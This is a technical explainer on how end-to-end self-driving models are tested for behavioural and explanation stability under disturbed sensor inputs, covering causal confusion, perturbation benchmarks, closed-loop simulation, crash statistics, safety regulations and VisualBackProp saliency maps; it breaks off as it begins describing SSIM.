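# Joint assessment of robustness and interpretability in end-to-end autonomous driving models

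## Why driving models are tested for two kinds of stability

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns camera images, sometimes combined with readings from other sensors, into steering commands or a path for the car to follow. Engineers train the network as a whole, so it contains no separate program for finding pedestrians or reading signs. Joint assessment of robustness and interpretability tests both whether the model still drives much the same way when the images are noisy, foggy or otherwise disturbed, and whether the explanation of its driving stays the same when the disturbance gives no reason for it to change.

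*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, traces end-to-end driving to 1988 and a simple network called ALVINN, which steered using a camera and a laser range finder. The chip-maker Nvidia revived the idea once graphics processors made larger networks practical. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) continues the history to vision-language-action models, which take images, write reasoning in words and output a driving path.

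The conventional alternative is a chain of modules. One detects objects and outputs boxes around them, another predicts where those objects will go, and a planner, often a set of hand-written rules, picks a path. If the car hits a cyclist, an engineer can check each module's output and may find that the detector missed the cyclist, or that the planner chose a bad path even though the detector had found the cyclist. Chen and colleagues consider this ease of debugging an advantage, but errors compound from module to module, and each module has its own training goal, which may have little to do with driving safely.

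The layers of an end-to-end model pass each other long lists of unlabelled numbers. After a crash, an engineer has the images, a wrong steering angle and many of these numbers in between. Some models also produce labelled outputs, such as a map of the drivable road or a list of nearby vehicles, but Chen and colleagues point out that most of them use these only as extra training tasks, with no explicit effect on the final decision. A correct box around a cyclist therefore doesn't show that the cyclist affected the steering.

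### Driving well for the wrong reason

End-to-end models usually learn by imitation. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the training data are pairs (s, a), where s is what the sensors recorded and a is what an expert driver did at that moment. Training adjusts the network until its action π(s) is close to a on average. This procedure does not take into account why the driver acted.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard account of the problem. In its example, one network sees the view through the windshield and the dashboard, while an identical network sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. A lamp on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error, but only the one that can't see the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the lamp is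 on, but the lamp comes on only when the network brakes.

Testing on unseen recordings would not catch this. The driver's action at time t depends on some parts of the scene (a pedestrian) and not on others (the lamp). But the previous scene and action shape everything the camera sees at time t, so the irrelevant parts still correlate with what the driver does next. The correlation holds in every recording of the expert, including those the researchers keep back for testing. It breaks when the network drives, because its own actions now produce the next image. De Haan and colleagues explain the remedy in terms of intervention, in which someone switches the lamp on or off by hand and observes what the driver does. Switching the lamp does not affect what a human driver does, and it would not affect a network that relied only on the true causes of the expert's actions.

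Researchers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test runs the model on recorded data, so its output doesn't affect its next input. In a closed-loop test, run in a simulator or a real car, each output changes the next input, so small mistakes can compound. Closed-loop testing exposes the model to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in its training data and those in use. Rain, nightfall, an unfamiliar city or a new camera can cause this shift. The model's own errors can also cause it, because a car that drifts towards the kerb gets camera views that seldom appear in recordings of careful driving.

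To show that the problem can arise in practice, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of standard control tasks. In the video game Pong, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The network with the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. For driving, they reprinted results from an earlier study (its first author is also named Wang) that trained two networks in scenery from the game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's past positions as input and one without.

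| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The spreads overlap, so the collision counts alone would be weak evidence, but all three driving measures differ in the same direction and the open-loop measure differs in the opposite direction. The comparison shows a symptom, but the mechanism has to be inferred. This is unlike the Pong experiment, where the researchers had planted the misleading cue themselves and knew what it was.

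The most likely mechanism in driving is that the model copies the car's previous action. Cars move smoothly, so that action is an excellent guess at what the car should do now. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this copying as a specific and widespread form of causal confusion. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a red light. For many frames the speed is zero and the correct action is to brake, so a model can learn to brake because its speed is low. Such a model matches the human driver until the light turns green, then keeps braking. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues describe the same pattern in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), noting that causally confused models have low open-loop error but perform poorly in closed loop.

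Chen and colleagues report that many strong systems give the model only a single frame, which removes most information about past motion but also makes it harder to tell how other cars are moving. They caution that studies of remedies for causal confusion have mostly used environments modified to make the problem easy to study. It is therefore clearer that causal confusion occurs than how much it harms the best current driving models.

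A closed-loop test can show that a confused model drives badly, but it may not show which cue misled the model. If that cue stays reliable throughout the test route, the test may not reveal the problem at all. These limits are a reason to examine the model's explanations as well.

### The two criteria

In this literature, an explanation is any account of what in the input led to the output. It may be a sentence, a list of named concepts such as "car ahead", or a saliency map, which marks the pixels a method scores as most important. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) adopts a definition of explainability from an ISO standard that covers all of these: the system expresses the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand.

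Write x for the input, d for a disturbance, f(x) for the model's output and e(x) for the explanation of that output. The two criteria are then:

- Behaviour is stable if f(x) and f(x + d) stay close.
- An explanation is stable if e(x) and e(x + d) stay close.

"Close" needs a measure and a threshold in each case. For behaviour, the measure might be degrees of steering or metres between two planned paths. For a saliency map, it might be a score for how similar two images are. These measures have no common unit, so a tester can't work out from the definitions how much change in a map is as bad as one degree of steering. The plus sign is also loose shorthand, because fog and dimming transform the whole picture rather than adding something to each pixel as camera noise does.

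Neither criterion measures accuracy. A model that always steers straight ahead has perfectly stable behaviour, but it will leave the road at the first bend. The International Transport Forum's definition of robustness, which also comes from an ISO standard, is more demanding. Under that definition, robustness is the extent to which a system maintains its functional correctness, so a system that was never correct cannot be robust.

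Explanation stability is also separate from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what caused the output. A method that highlighted the same patch of road in the middle of every image, whatever the network was doing, would produce perfectly stable maps that explained nothing. Chen and colleagues judge that the faithfulness of attention maps (images of the weights by which some networks combine parts of their input) remains limited, and that the validity of saliency maps is hard to evaluate. In the red-light example, if the model brakes because of a speedometer reading, no map of the camera image can show the cause, however faithfully the method treats the pixels.

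### Four outcomes at a crossing

For example, a car might approach a crossing as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Given a clean camera image, the model brakes, and the saliency map highlights the pedestrian. A tester then adds camera noise too slight to affect a human driver.

The model may still brake with the map still on the pedestrian, so that both behaviour and explanation are stable. This is the desired result, but it doesn't show that the model brakes for the right reason. The network with the dashboard lamp could also pass, because it would brake whenever the lamp was on, and a faithful map would mark the lamp with or without the noise. A stability score only measures how much the explanation changes, so somebody still has to look at the map to see whether it marks the right thing.

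A model may brake just as firmly as before even though its explanation map has shifted from the pedestrian to a shop sign. A behavioural test would record a pass. The network may have switched to a cue that happens to accompany pedestrians on this street but may be missing on the next, or it may be working much as before and the explanation method is fragile. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Written explanations can shift too. Atakishiyev (2024), in *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles*, showed a vision-language model five traffic scenes and found that its seemingly correct explanations gave way to false ones when the questions were misleading.

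The reverse case is more dangerous. The saliency map stays fixed on the pedestrian, but the braking command drops from firm to slight and the car hits the pedestrian. A test of the explanation alone would still pass the model. A saliency map shows which pixels influence the output but not how the network uses them, so the output can change while the map stays the same.

Finally, the noise may disrupt both the driving and the explanation. The car swerves, and the map moves from the pedestrian to a patch of glare. The driving is bad, but the explanation changes with it, which gives an engineer somewhere to start. Atakishiyev describes a somewhat similar real fault at a test site where somebody had altered a 35-mph speed sign. Tesla's driver-assistance system read it as 85, and the car's display showed the wrong limit, so anyone watching the display could have seen the mistake.

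All four outcomes apply only when the disturbance gives no reason to drive differently. If the pedestrian is removed or a red light turns green, the right action changes, and a good explanation should change with it. An explanation that stays the same has failed, whatever its stability score. Thick fog is an intermediate case. It gives a careful driver a new reason to slow down, so a test that counted the slowing as instability would penalise good driving. Choosing the disturbances therefore involves judging which changes should affect driving.

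The choice of disturbance also determines whether the tests can detect causal confusion. Light noise leaves the dashboard lamp visible, so both scores stay high. Covering the lamp is also a disturbance, and although it wouldn't matter to a competent driver, the confused network would no longer brake.

### What safety standards ask for

Carmakers have a more practical reason to collect this evidence, since they have to argue that their systems are safe. ISO 21448, a standard from 2022, covers hazards caused by shortcomings in a system's design rather than by a malfunction, such as when glare obscures a camera's view. Developers who follow it search for the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

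ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Its table of contents lists categories of evidence, virtual and physical testing, and periodic re-evaluation of the argument once cars are in use. The document focuses on machine learning but does not go into the details of deep neural networks. It is still current, although ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

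The United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template that each country can choose whether to adopt into law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, will bind the countries that apply it but is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

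Both texts centre on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which described the drafts in May, the case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists audited safety management, simulation, track tests, road trials and monitoring after release as supporting material. The drafts rely on this material more than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Cars whose driver must supervise throughout fall under other rules, including *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

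These summaries mention no test of a model's explanations. The International Transport Forum comes closer by recommending that designers build AI systems to explain how specific decisions follow from specific inputs. The UN rules let manufacturers choose much of their evidence, so a carmaker could include explanation stability in a safety case. It would then have to persuade the approving authority that stable explanations are relevant to crash risk.

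## Testing behaviour with disturbed inputs and closed-loop driving

Most tests of behavioural stability use software to apply perturbations, which degrade a clean sensor reading in a known way and by a known amount. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) gathers 72 perturbations from earlier work, 41 for cameras and 31 for LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding objects. The camera perturbations fall into six families.

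| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, speckle, JPEG compression |
| Blur | defocus, motion blur, view through rough glass |
| Weather and light | fog, snow, rain, sun glare, darkening |
| Distortion | pixelation, stretching |
| Overlaid patterns | splatter, blanked-out rectangles, pasted objects |
| Colour | false colour, white balance, greyscale |

The LiDAR perturbations delete points, move them or add false ones to imitate snow, interference between scanners and similar faults. *RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark for end-to-end driving models, has a smaller set of 17 image corruptions, sorted into noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. Both collections have five severity levels for camera images. The levels only compare severity within one type of disturbance, so level 3 fog and level 3 blur may not be equally hard to see through.

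Some tests simulate particular sensor faults. *PriorEye* (2026) puts fingerprints and handprints on the simulated lens. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulates two attacks on camera hardware. In one, sound waves disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture. In the other, electromagnetic interference leaves coloured strips across the picture.

Changes of season and time of day usually come from real recordings. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) trained networks on summer and winter drives, then tested them on autumn, spring and night drives as well. Real night recordings are more convincing than darkened photographs, but headlights, shadows and glare all change at once. There is also no daytime image of the same moment, so a tester can't compute how much the output changed between the original input x and the disturbed input x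 + d.

### Putting noise on one scale

Gaussian noise adds to every pixel a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Some papers give its strength as a variance and others as a standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Image software may also store brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Readers need to know both conventions to interpret a figure such as "0.1".

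| Variance, pixels 0–1 | Standard deviation, pixels 0–1 | Standard deviation, pixels 0–255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 114 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 140 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 81 is heavy. It changes about a third of all pixels by more than 81 brightness levels, before any clipping at black and white.

Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) tested small recurrent networks with variances of 0.1 and 0.2 in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*. They don't state the pixel range, but during training they shifted brightness at random by up to 0.4, which would have almost no effect on a scale of 0 to 255. The first two rows of the table therefore probably apply.

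Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Matters*, tested a one-tenth-scale car at noise levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, again without stating the range of pixel values. On a 0–255 scale, a variance of 0.1 would typically shift a pixel by a third of one brightness step, far too little to explain why three of their four models crashed. A range of 0 to 1 is more likely. However, the paper describes 0.1 as the variance in its text but labels it σ, the usual symbol for standard deviation, in its captions. On a range of 0 to 1, the noise would be equivalent to about 81 of the 255 brightness steps if 0.1 was the variance, but only about 26 if it was the standard deviation.

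Lechner's group also tested networks on arcade games, adding uniform noise in the range ±16 or ±32 on the 0–255 scale. The standard deviations are about 9 and 18, so even the stronger noise has less than a quarter of the standard deviation of noise with a variance of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. A network that tolerates the noise in one of these studies might therefore fail at the levels used in another.

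The effect of a disturbance depends on how it is spread across the image as well as on its strength. Independent pixel noise shrinks when a network averages neighbouring pixels. Over a 5 by 5 patch, a standard deviation of 81 falls to about 16. This may be why some networks can keep driving despite noise that looks terrible to a person. Fog reduces contrast across a whole region at once, and averaging can't restore it.

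### How a closed-loop test runs

Sahu's group used CARLA, a driving simulator, in steps of 0.05 seconds. Each step of such a test goes as follows:

1. The simulator draws what the cameras would see from the car's current position.
2. The test software applies the perturbation.
3. The model outputs steering and speed commands, or a path that a separate controller converts into commands.
4. The simulator moves the car and the other traffic forward by one step.
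5. The cycle repeats until the car finishes the route, gets stuck or runs out of time.

In this set-up the simulator pauses until the model produces an output, so a slow model's results don't suffer. A real car keeps moving while the model computes. Clement's small car lost about 7 of its 30 camera frames each second because its computer couldn't keep up, although its best model still completed its laps.

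Small steering errors accumulate because they change the car's heading, and the car then drifts sideways as it moves forward. Suppose a model on a straight road steers slightly left, so that the car follows a circle of radius 500 metres. The curvature error κ is then 1/500, or 0.002 per metre. After a distance s, the car has drifted sideways by about κs²/2. That is 10 centimetres after 10 metres, 40 centimetres after 20 metres and 2.5 metres after 50 metres, when the car has left its lane.

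Suppose two driving models make steering errors of the same size, but one always errs in the same direction while the other alternates rapidly between left and right. The first car drifts out of its lane, while the second wobbles a little and stays in. An open-loop test that averages the squared steering error gives both models the same score. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López et al., 2018) uses this contrast to explain why average error can be a poor guide to how well a model drives.

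The calculation assumes that the model never reacts to its own drift. When the lane shifts in the image, a good model steers back to correct the error, but a model trained on few off-centre views may drift further. Both Farsang's and Lechner's groups therefore included training images from a car placed at an angle to the road, with the correct recovery steering as the target.

*Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (Kim and Kong, 2026) points out a further difficulty with models that output a path. Each path can be close to the expert's while consecutive paths differ in direction or speed, so the controller receives a jerky series of instructions.

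### Simulators and pseudo-simulation

VISTA builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. When the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, VISTA produces the view the camera would have had from the new position. The images still look like a real road, and the test is closed-loop. Its scope in the studies here is narrow, though. Lechner's group held the speed constant and let the networks control only the steering, so their tests did not cover braking for pedestrians.

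CARLA is a closed-loop simulator that renders artificial towns with moving vehicles, pedestrians and adjustable weather. It can stage dangerous events without endangering anyone, but its images are computer-generated. The Bench2Drive benchmark uses closed-loop simulation to test a broad range of driving abilities.

NAVSIM gives the model images from one moment of a recorded drive, and the model plans the next few seconds. Software then moves the car along that plan on a map and checks for collisions, but the model gets no new images on the way. The second version adds pseudo-simulation, in which the model plans again from synthetic views prepared in advance at positions a car might reach. The views nearest the end of the first plan count most. This tests recovery from some unfamiliar positions, but it is not truly closed-loop because the model's mistakes cannot build up over a long drive.

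In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify NAVSIM as open-loop and compare it with AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real scenes. AlpaSim scores a run zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

| Model | NAVSIM score (out of 100) | AlpaSim score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 0.349 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 |
| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 0.907 |
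| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 |

The last two models had trained in AlpaSim, which partly explains their lead. Gao's group did not use HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, for training. Lao Siji and WA-JEPA tied at 0.46 on it, while AutoVLA scored 0.28. This gap is smaller, but still large for models that score within three points of each other on NAVSIM. The AlpaSim tests are also limited because the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and don't respond to the car.

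### Measuring how well the car drives

The crash rate is the share of runs that end in a crash. It depends on what counts as a crash and how long a run lasts. Farsang's group counted a crash when the car left the road. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022) also uses VISTA, but ends a lane-keeping run when the car is more than 2 metres off its lane, or after 200 steps. Readers can't compare these rates directly, since the same drive could count as a crash in one study and a success in the other.

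CARLA tests often report a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. In the version that Sahu's group used, hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

Trajectory similarity compares the path driven under disturbance with the path driven on clean images. Farsang's group reported it on a scale where higher is better, without giving a formula. One of their networks scored 0.970 in winter noise even though it left the road in 6% of such runs, so an average similarity near 1 does not rule out crashes. Lambertenghi's group used a more explicit measure, cross-track error. They used three normal runs to establish a reference region, then measured the car's sideways distance from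 it in each frame.

Smoothness is a separate matter. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L |x₁ − x₂|

for every pair of inputs. Farsang's group took x to be time and f to be the network's predicted road curvature. The smallest L that satisfies the inequality is then the fastest rate at which the prediction changed during the drive, and a smaller value means smoother driving. In research on robustness, the same term often describes how much an output can change when the *image* changes. Their L does not measure that.

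L depends only on the largest jump in predicted curvature between consecutive frames. If a network predicts curvatures of 0.010, 0.011, 0.010, 0.016 and 0.011 in five consecutive frames, the jump of 0.006 determines L, although the average jump is only about half that. Lambertenghi's group instead used the average change between consecutive steering commands, which they call jitter. Neither measure shows whether the car is in the right place.

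Ratios can also mislead. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that the well-known models UniAD and VAD kept their path error fairly steady under sensor corruption but did poorly on collision measures. OpenEMMA had a low relative increase in collisions because it already collided so often on clean images that it had little room to get worse.

### What a crash count can prove

Farsang's group ran each network 125 times per condition, and several networks never crashed under the lighter noise. This doesn't prove a crash rate of zero. If the true chance of a crash is p, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no crash in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest crash rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

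p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 125 runs, p is about 2.4%, or roughly one crash in 42 runs. A quick approximation is 3/n.

| Runs without a crash | Crash rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to Clement's small car, which had to complete five consecutive laps to pass. The second row applies to *PoSafeNet* (2026), which reports closed-loop results in VISTA over 100 runs.

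Small differences between networks are also weak evidence. If one network crashes three times in 125 runs and another never does, chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. Repeated runs over the same few recorded roads are less informative than the formula suggests, because they aren't fully independent. The limit applies only to the tested conditions, so a 2.4% limit for noisy summer images doesn't carry over to fog.

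### The gap between open-loop and closed-loop results

In 2018, Codevilla's group trained 45 steering models in CARLA, varying the training data, network depth and training method. They then compared each model's error on recorded drives with its success in reaching destinations. With recordings from a single forward camera, the correlation between the two had a magnitude of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

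Two of the models had similar open-loop errors, yet one completed most trips and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. Such mistakes are brief, so even large ones barely change an error averaged over hours of driving.

Better recordings raised the correlation more than changes to the error formula did. Adding drives in which someone had disturbed the steering raised it to 0.54, and adding two side-facing cameras raised it to 0.77. Both additions expose the model to views that a drifting car would encounter. Replacing squared error with absolute error gave a correlation of 0.61, but summing errors over consecutive frames, which should catch a steady bias, brought no further gain. Codevilla's group calculated these figures after discarding the half of the models with the worst open-loop error. Discarding them tends to lower the correlation,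 but it also reflects an engineer's usual task of choosing among decent models.

Lechner's group found more hopeful results for familiar conditions. They tuned 21 vision networks with equal care and ran each one 200 times per condition in VISTA. No network crashed in summer or winter, the seasons in the training data, but crash rates at night ranged from 16% to 67%. Careful training had closed the gap on familiar roads and in familiar seasons, but driving well in summer did not guarantee safe driving at night.

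They concluded in 2022 that the type of network mattered little and suggested using more varied data. In a later version of the work, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2024) named scale as the strongest factor under unfamiliar conditions. The 2022 results already suggested this, since the larger version crashed less often overall in five of the six designs that process images in patches and were tested in two sizes.

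Newer work still finds a gap between open-loop results and closed-loop driving. Clement's group trained 20 combinations of image processor and recurrent network for their small car. The one with the lowest open-loop error crashed on the track, while another with the same image processor and an error about 50% higher finished its five laps. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and text, on three levels of open-loop questions. Scores for recognising what is in the scene had a rank correlation of 0.664 with closed-loop driving performance. The correlation fell to 0.596 for combining those facts into a picture of the scene and to 0.418 for higher-level reasoning.

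### Seventy-two perturbations on a real street

Codevilla and Lechner compared models with each other. Lambertenghi's group instead tested whether ranking disturbances by the harm they do on recorded data gives the same order in a real car. They used a Volkswagen Passat with cameras, LiDAR and computer-controlled steering on a 450-metre public two-way street. The street has three curves and no lane markings, and parked cars partly block the lane.

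The car ran two separate driving systems. The first is an eight-layer end-to-end model that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle. It was trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street. The second uses LiDAR and has a conventional modular design, so its results don't concern end-to-end driving.

The tests had three stages. First, the researchers perturbed a 128-second recording and measured how far each system's output moved from its output on the clean recording. For the steering model, this directly measures the distance between f(x) and f(x + d). Next, they replayed recordings on the car's computers to check whether each perturbation ran fast enough for live use, within 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a LiDAR scan. Finally, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h. They began at the highest severity and moved down a level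 after each failure. The camera runs used a shorter stretch of the street with two turns.

The speed check removed some of the most interesting cases, including camera fog and rain, so this version of the test has no road results for either. Some LiDAR snow models needed more than 20 seconds per scan, so the group wrote simpler versions of the LiDAR weather effects that ran in a few milliseconds.

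The open-loop results did not reliably predict driving behaviour on the street. The middle column below gives the largest mean squared change in steering angle across severities.

| Camera perturbation | Steering change on recording | Result on the street at highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 5.78 | Steering too erratic to start |
| Raindrops | 1.88 | Completed |
| Histogram equalisation (contrast stretching) | 1.30 | Completed |
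| JPEG compression | 0.73 | Oversteered |
| Glass blur | 0.50 | Oversteered |
| Pixelation | 0.39 | Oversteered after 72% of the route |
| Gaussian noise | 0.25 | Completed |
| High-pass filter (keeps fine detail) | 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route |

The worst disturbance on the recording was also disastrous on the street, but the other disturbances ranked differently in the two tests. On the recording, artificial raindrops changed the steering almost five times as much as pixelation did, yet the car completed the route with raindrops and failed with pixelation. The car also completed the route under histogram equalisation but drove poorly, with more steering jitter than under any other camera perturbation.

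Across all matched settings, the rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure on the street was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64). The largest single steering deviation correlated no better with failure, at 0.55. None of the five most harmful settings by steering error was among the five most harmful by failure rate.

The correlation is stronger evidence than the comparison of top fives. The group made 119 runs on the street across more than 50 disturbances, several of them at more than one severity, so most settings got a single run. A single run either fails or doesn't, so many settings tie for worst and any top five is partly arbitrary. One run also can't show whether a failure came from the disturbance or from chance. Even so, a tester who used the recording to choose which disturbances to try on the road would have missed several that caused failures.

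Failures clustered at particular places, especially the turns in the middle of the route. A disturbance that disrupts the steering for half a second may be harmless on a straight road but make the car hit a parked vehicle after a bend. The recording included the same bends, but averaging over 128 seconds hid their effect.

For the LiDAR system, the link was weaker still. The loss of detected objects had a rank correlation of 0.40 with failure, and the error in their estimated position had no clear relationship with it. Two ways of thinning the scan each left about 75% of detections intact on the recording, but the car drove safely with one and collided with the other. During the live runs, the system detected nearby vehicles at least 94% of the time but sometimes lost them for a few frames. The researchers suspect that a brief gap at the wrong moment was enough to mislead the planner.

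### Training on the disturbances

Lambertenghi's group then fine-tuned the steering model on its original images and one perturbed copy of each. They drove the original and the fine-tuned model three times each along the full street in five real conditions.

| Condition | Original model, runs completed | Fine-tuned model, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
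| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun and glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions together, the original model completed one of 12 runs and the fine-tuned model completed all 12. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The extra training didn't harm driving in normal conditions, where the average cross-track error fell from 1.18 to 1.02. But a failure rate of up to 22% is still plausible after 12 runs without a failure, and the comparison involves only one network of each kind. The results are good evidence that artificial disturbances can prepare a model for real ones. Because all 12 runs took place on the street where both models had trained, they are weak evidence of how the model would drive elsewhere.

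Artificial raindrops at the highest severity did not stop the original model, but real drops on the windscreen stopped it in all three runs, after 35% to 61% of the route. The comparison isn't exact, because the artificial test used a shorter route on a different day. Still, a tester who relied on the artificial raindrops would have wrongly judged the model safe to drive with real ones.

### Other closed-loop results under disturbance

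Sahu's group tested two stronger driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, which both combine cameras with LiDAR, on a busy 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The researchers disturbed only the camera images, yet in the worst case the driving score fell by 99%. Even intermittent disturbances could cause a catastrophic failure. The undisturbed LiDAR did not reliably prevent failure, although a single route can't show how common such failures would be.

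*RobustE2E* found that noise and weather did the most damage among its four groups of natural corruption, followed by blur and then digital distortion. The Passat, however, completed its route under Gaussian, impulse and speckle noise at the highest severity but failed under JPEG compression and pixelation, which *RobustE2E* counts as digital distortions. The two studies tested very different networks, and their severity levels may not match. *RobustE2E* also tested closed-loop driving, in simulation and with a small robot car, but there it used adversarial noise, which an attacker computes to mislead a network. Its ranking of natural corruptions therefore needs checking in closed loop before a carmaker uses it to decide which disturbances to test.

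Smoother output may help even without a disturbance. Kim and Kong gave a model extra training targets that described how an expert's path and speed change in different situations, such as turning or avoiding a hazard. On 100 short CARLA routes, its driving score rose by 28.0%, its collisions per kilometre fell by 62.3%, and measures of jerk also improved. The targets included information about hazards as well as smoothness, so better anticipation may have reduced collisions as much as steadier steering did.

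## Testing whether saliency maps stay the same under noise

Several of the groups that tested driving under noise also tested whether the saliency maps stayed similar. They computed a map for a clean camera image, added noise to the image, computed the map again and scored how similar the two maps were. Farsang and colleagues computed the maps with VisualBackProp, originally a debugging aid for steering networks, and compared them with the structural similarity index (SSIM), originally a measure of how badly a picture has degraded. The result of a noise test depends heavily on how both methods work.

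### How VisualBackProp draws a map

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. Early layers have large, detailed feature maps that respond to almost everything, while deep layers have small, coarse ones. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, assumed that the deep maps contain less that is irrelevant to the output, so they used them to filter the detailed ones:

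1. Run the network on the image as usual and keep every layer's feature maps. Negative values have already become zero by this point.
2. Within each layer, average the feature maps into a single map.
3. Enlarge the deepest average to the size of the average from the layer before it.
4. Multiply the two, cell by cell.
5. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next average, and repeat back to the image.
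6. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose a network with two layers processes a strip of four pixels. If the deepest layer's average is (0, 3) and the earlier layer's is (1, 2, 0, 4), enlarging the deepest average to four values gives (0, 0, 3, 3). Multiplying the two averages position by position gives (0, 0, 0, 12), which rescales to (0, 0, 0, 1). The earlier layer's response of 2 in the second position disappears because the deepest layer's enlarged average is 0 there.

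In one of the networks Bojarski's group tested, the image was 640 pixels wide, but the deepest feature maps had a single row of 17 cells. The fine outlines in a finished saliency map therefore come from the early layers, and the deepest layer only determines which broad areas remain. The method is fast because the network has already computed the feature maps to drive. Each saliency map took 2 milliseconds, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that gave similar maps.

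### What the map leaves out

Bojarski's group also worked out what the procedure computes. Apart from a constant, a pixel's score is

pixel value × Σ (product of the activations *a* along a path),

where the sum covers every path from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. The group defines the pixel's actual contribution to that layer by a similar sum, in which each factor *a* becomes *aw*/(*a* + *b*). Here *w* is the weight of the connection and *b* is the unit's bias, a constant learned in training. VisualBackProp drops the weights and biases. The group argues that this matters little when the filters are small, but a strong activation may still feed into a weight near zero and so contribute almost nothing.

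Both sums also leave out every layer after the last convolutional one, which is a bigger omission. In *VisualBackProp*'s own steering networks, three further layers turn the features into a steering angle. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that the method ignores such layers, which makes it hard to claim that the map marks what contributes to the output. In Farsang's networks, the sums leave out the recurrent network, which combines the current features with a memory of earlier frames to produce the steering.

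Suppose the convolutional layers respond strongly to both a parked car and a lane marking, but the recurrent network uses only the lane marking to steer. VisualBackProp would highlight both. If an engineer replaced the recurrent network's weights with random numbers, the car would probably leave the road, but the saliency map for any given image would stay the same.

The maps in Farsang's comparison do differ, because each recurrent network trained together with its own set of convolutional layers. The sets started with the same design but learned different features. A stable map is therefore evidence about these features, but it does not guarantee stable steering, because the averaging in step 2 can hide a change in the features. For example, if one filter detects left bends and another detects right bends, noise could change their activations at some point from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The average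 is 2 both times, so the map stays the same while the steering may reverse.

### Scoring the similarity of two maps

SSIM compares two images patch by patch and averages the results. For patches A and B it multiplies three factors:

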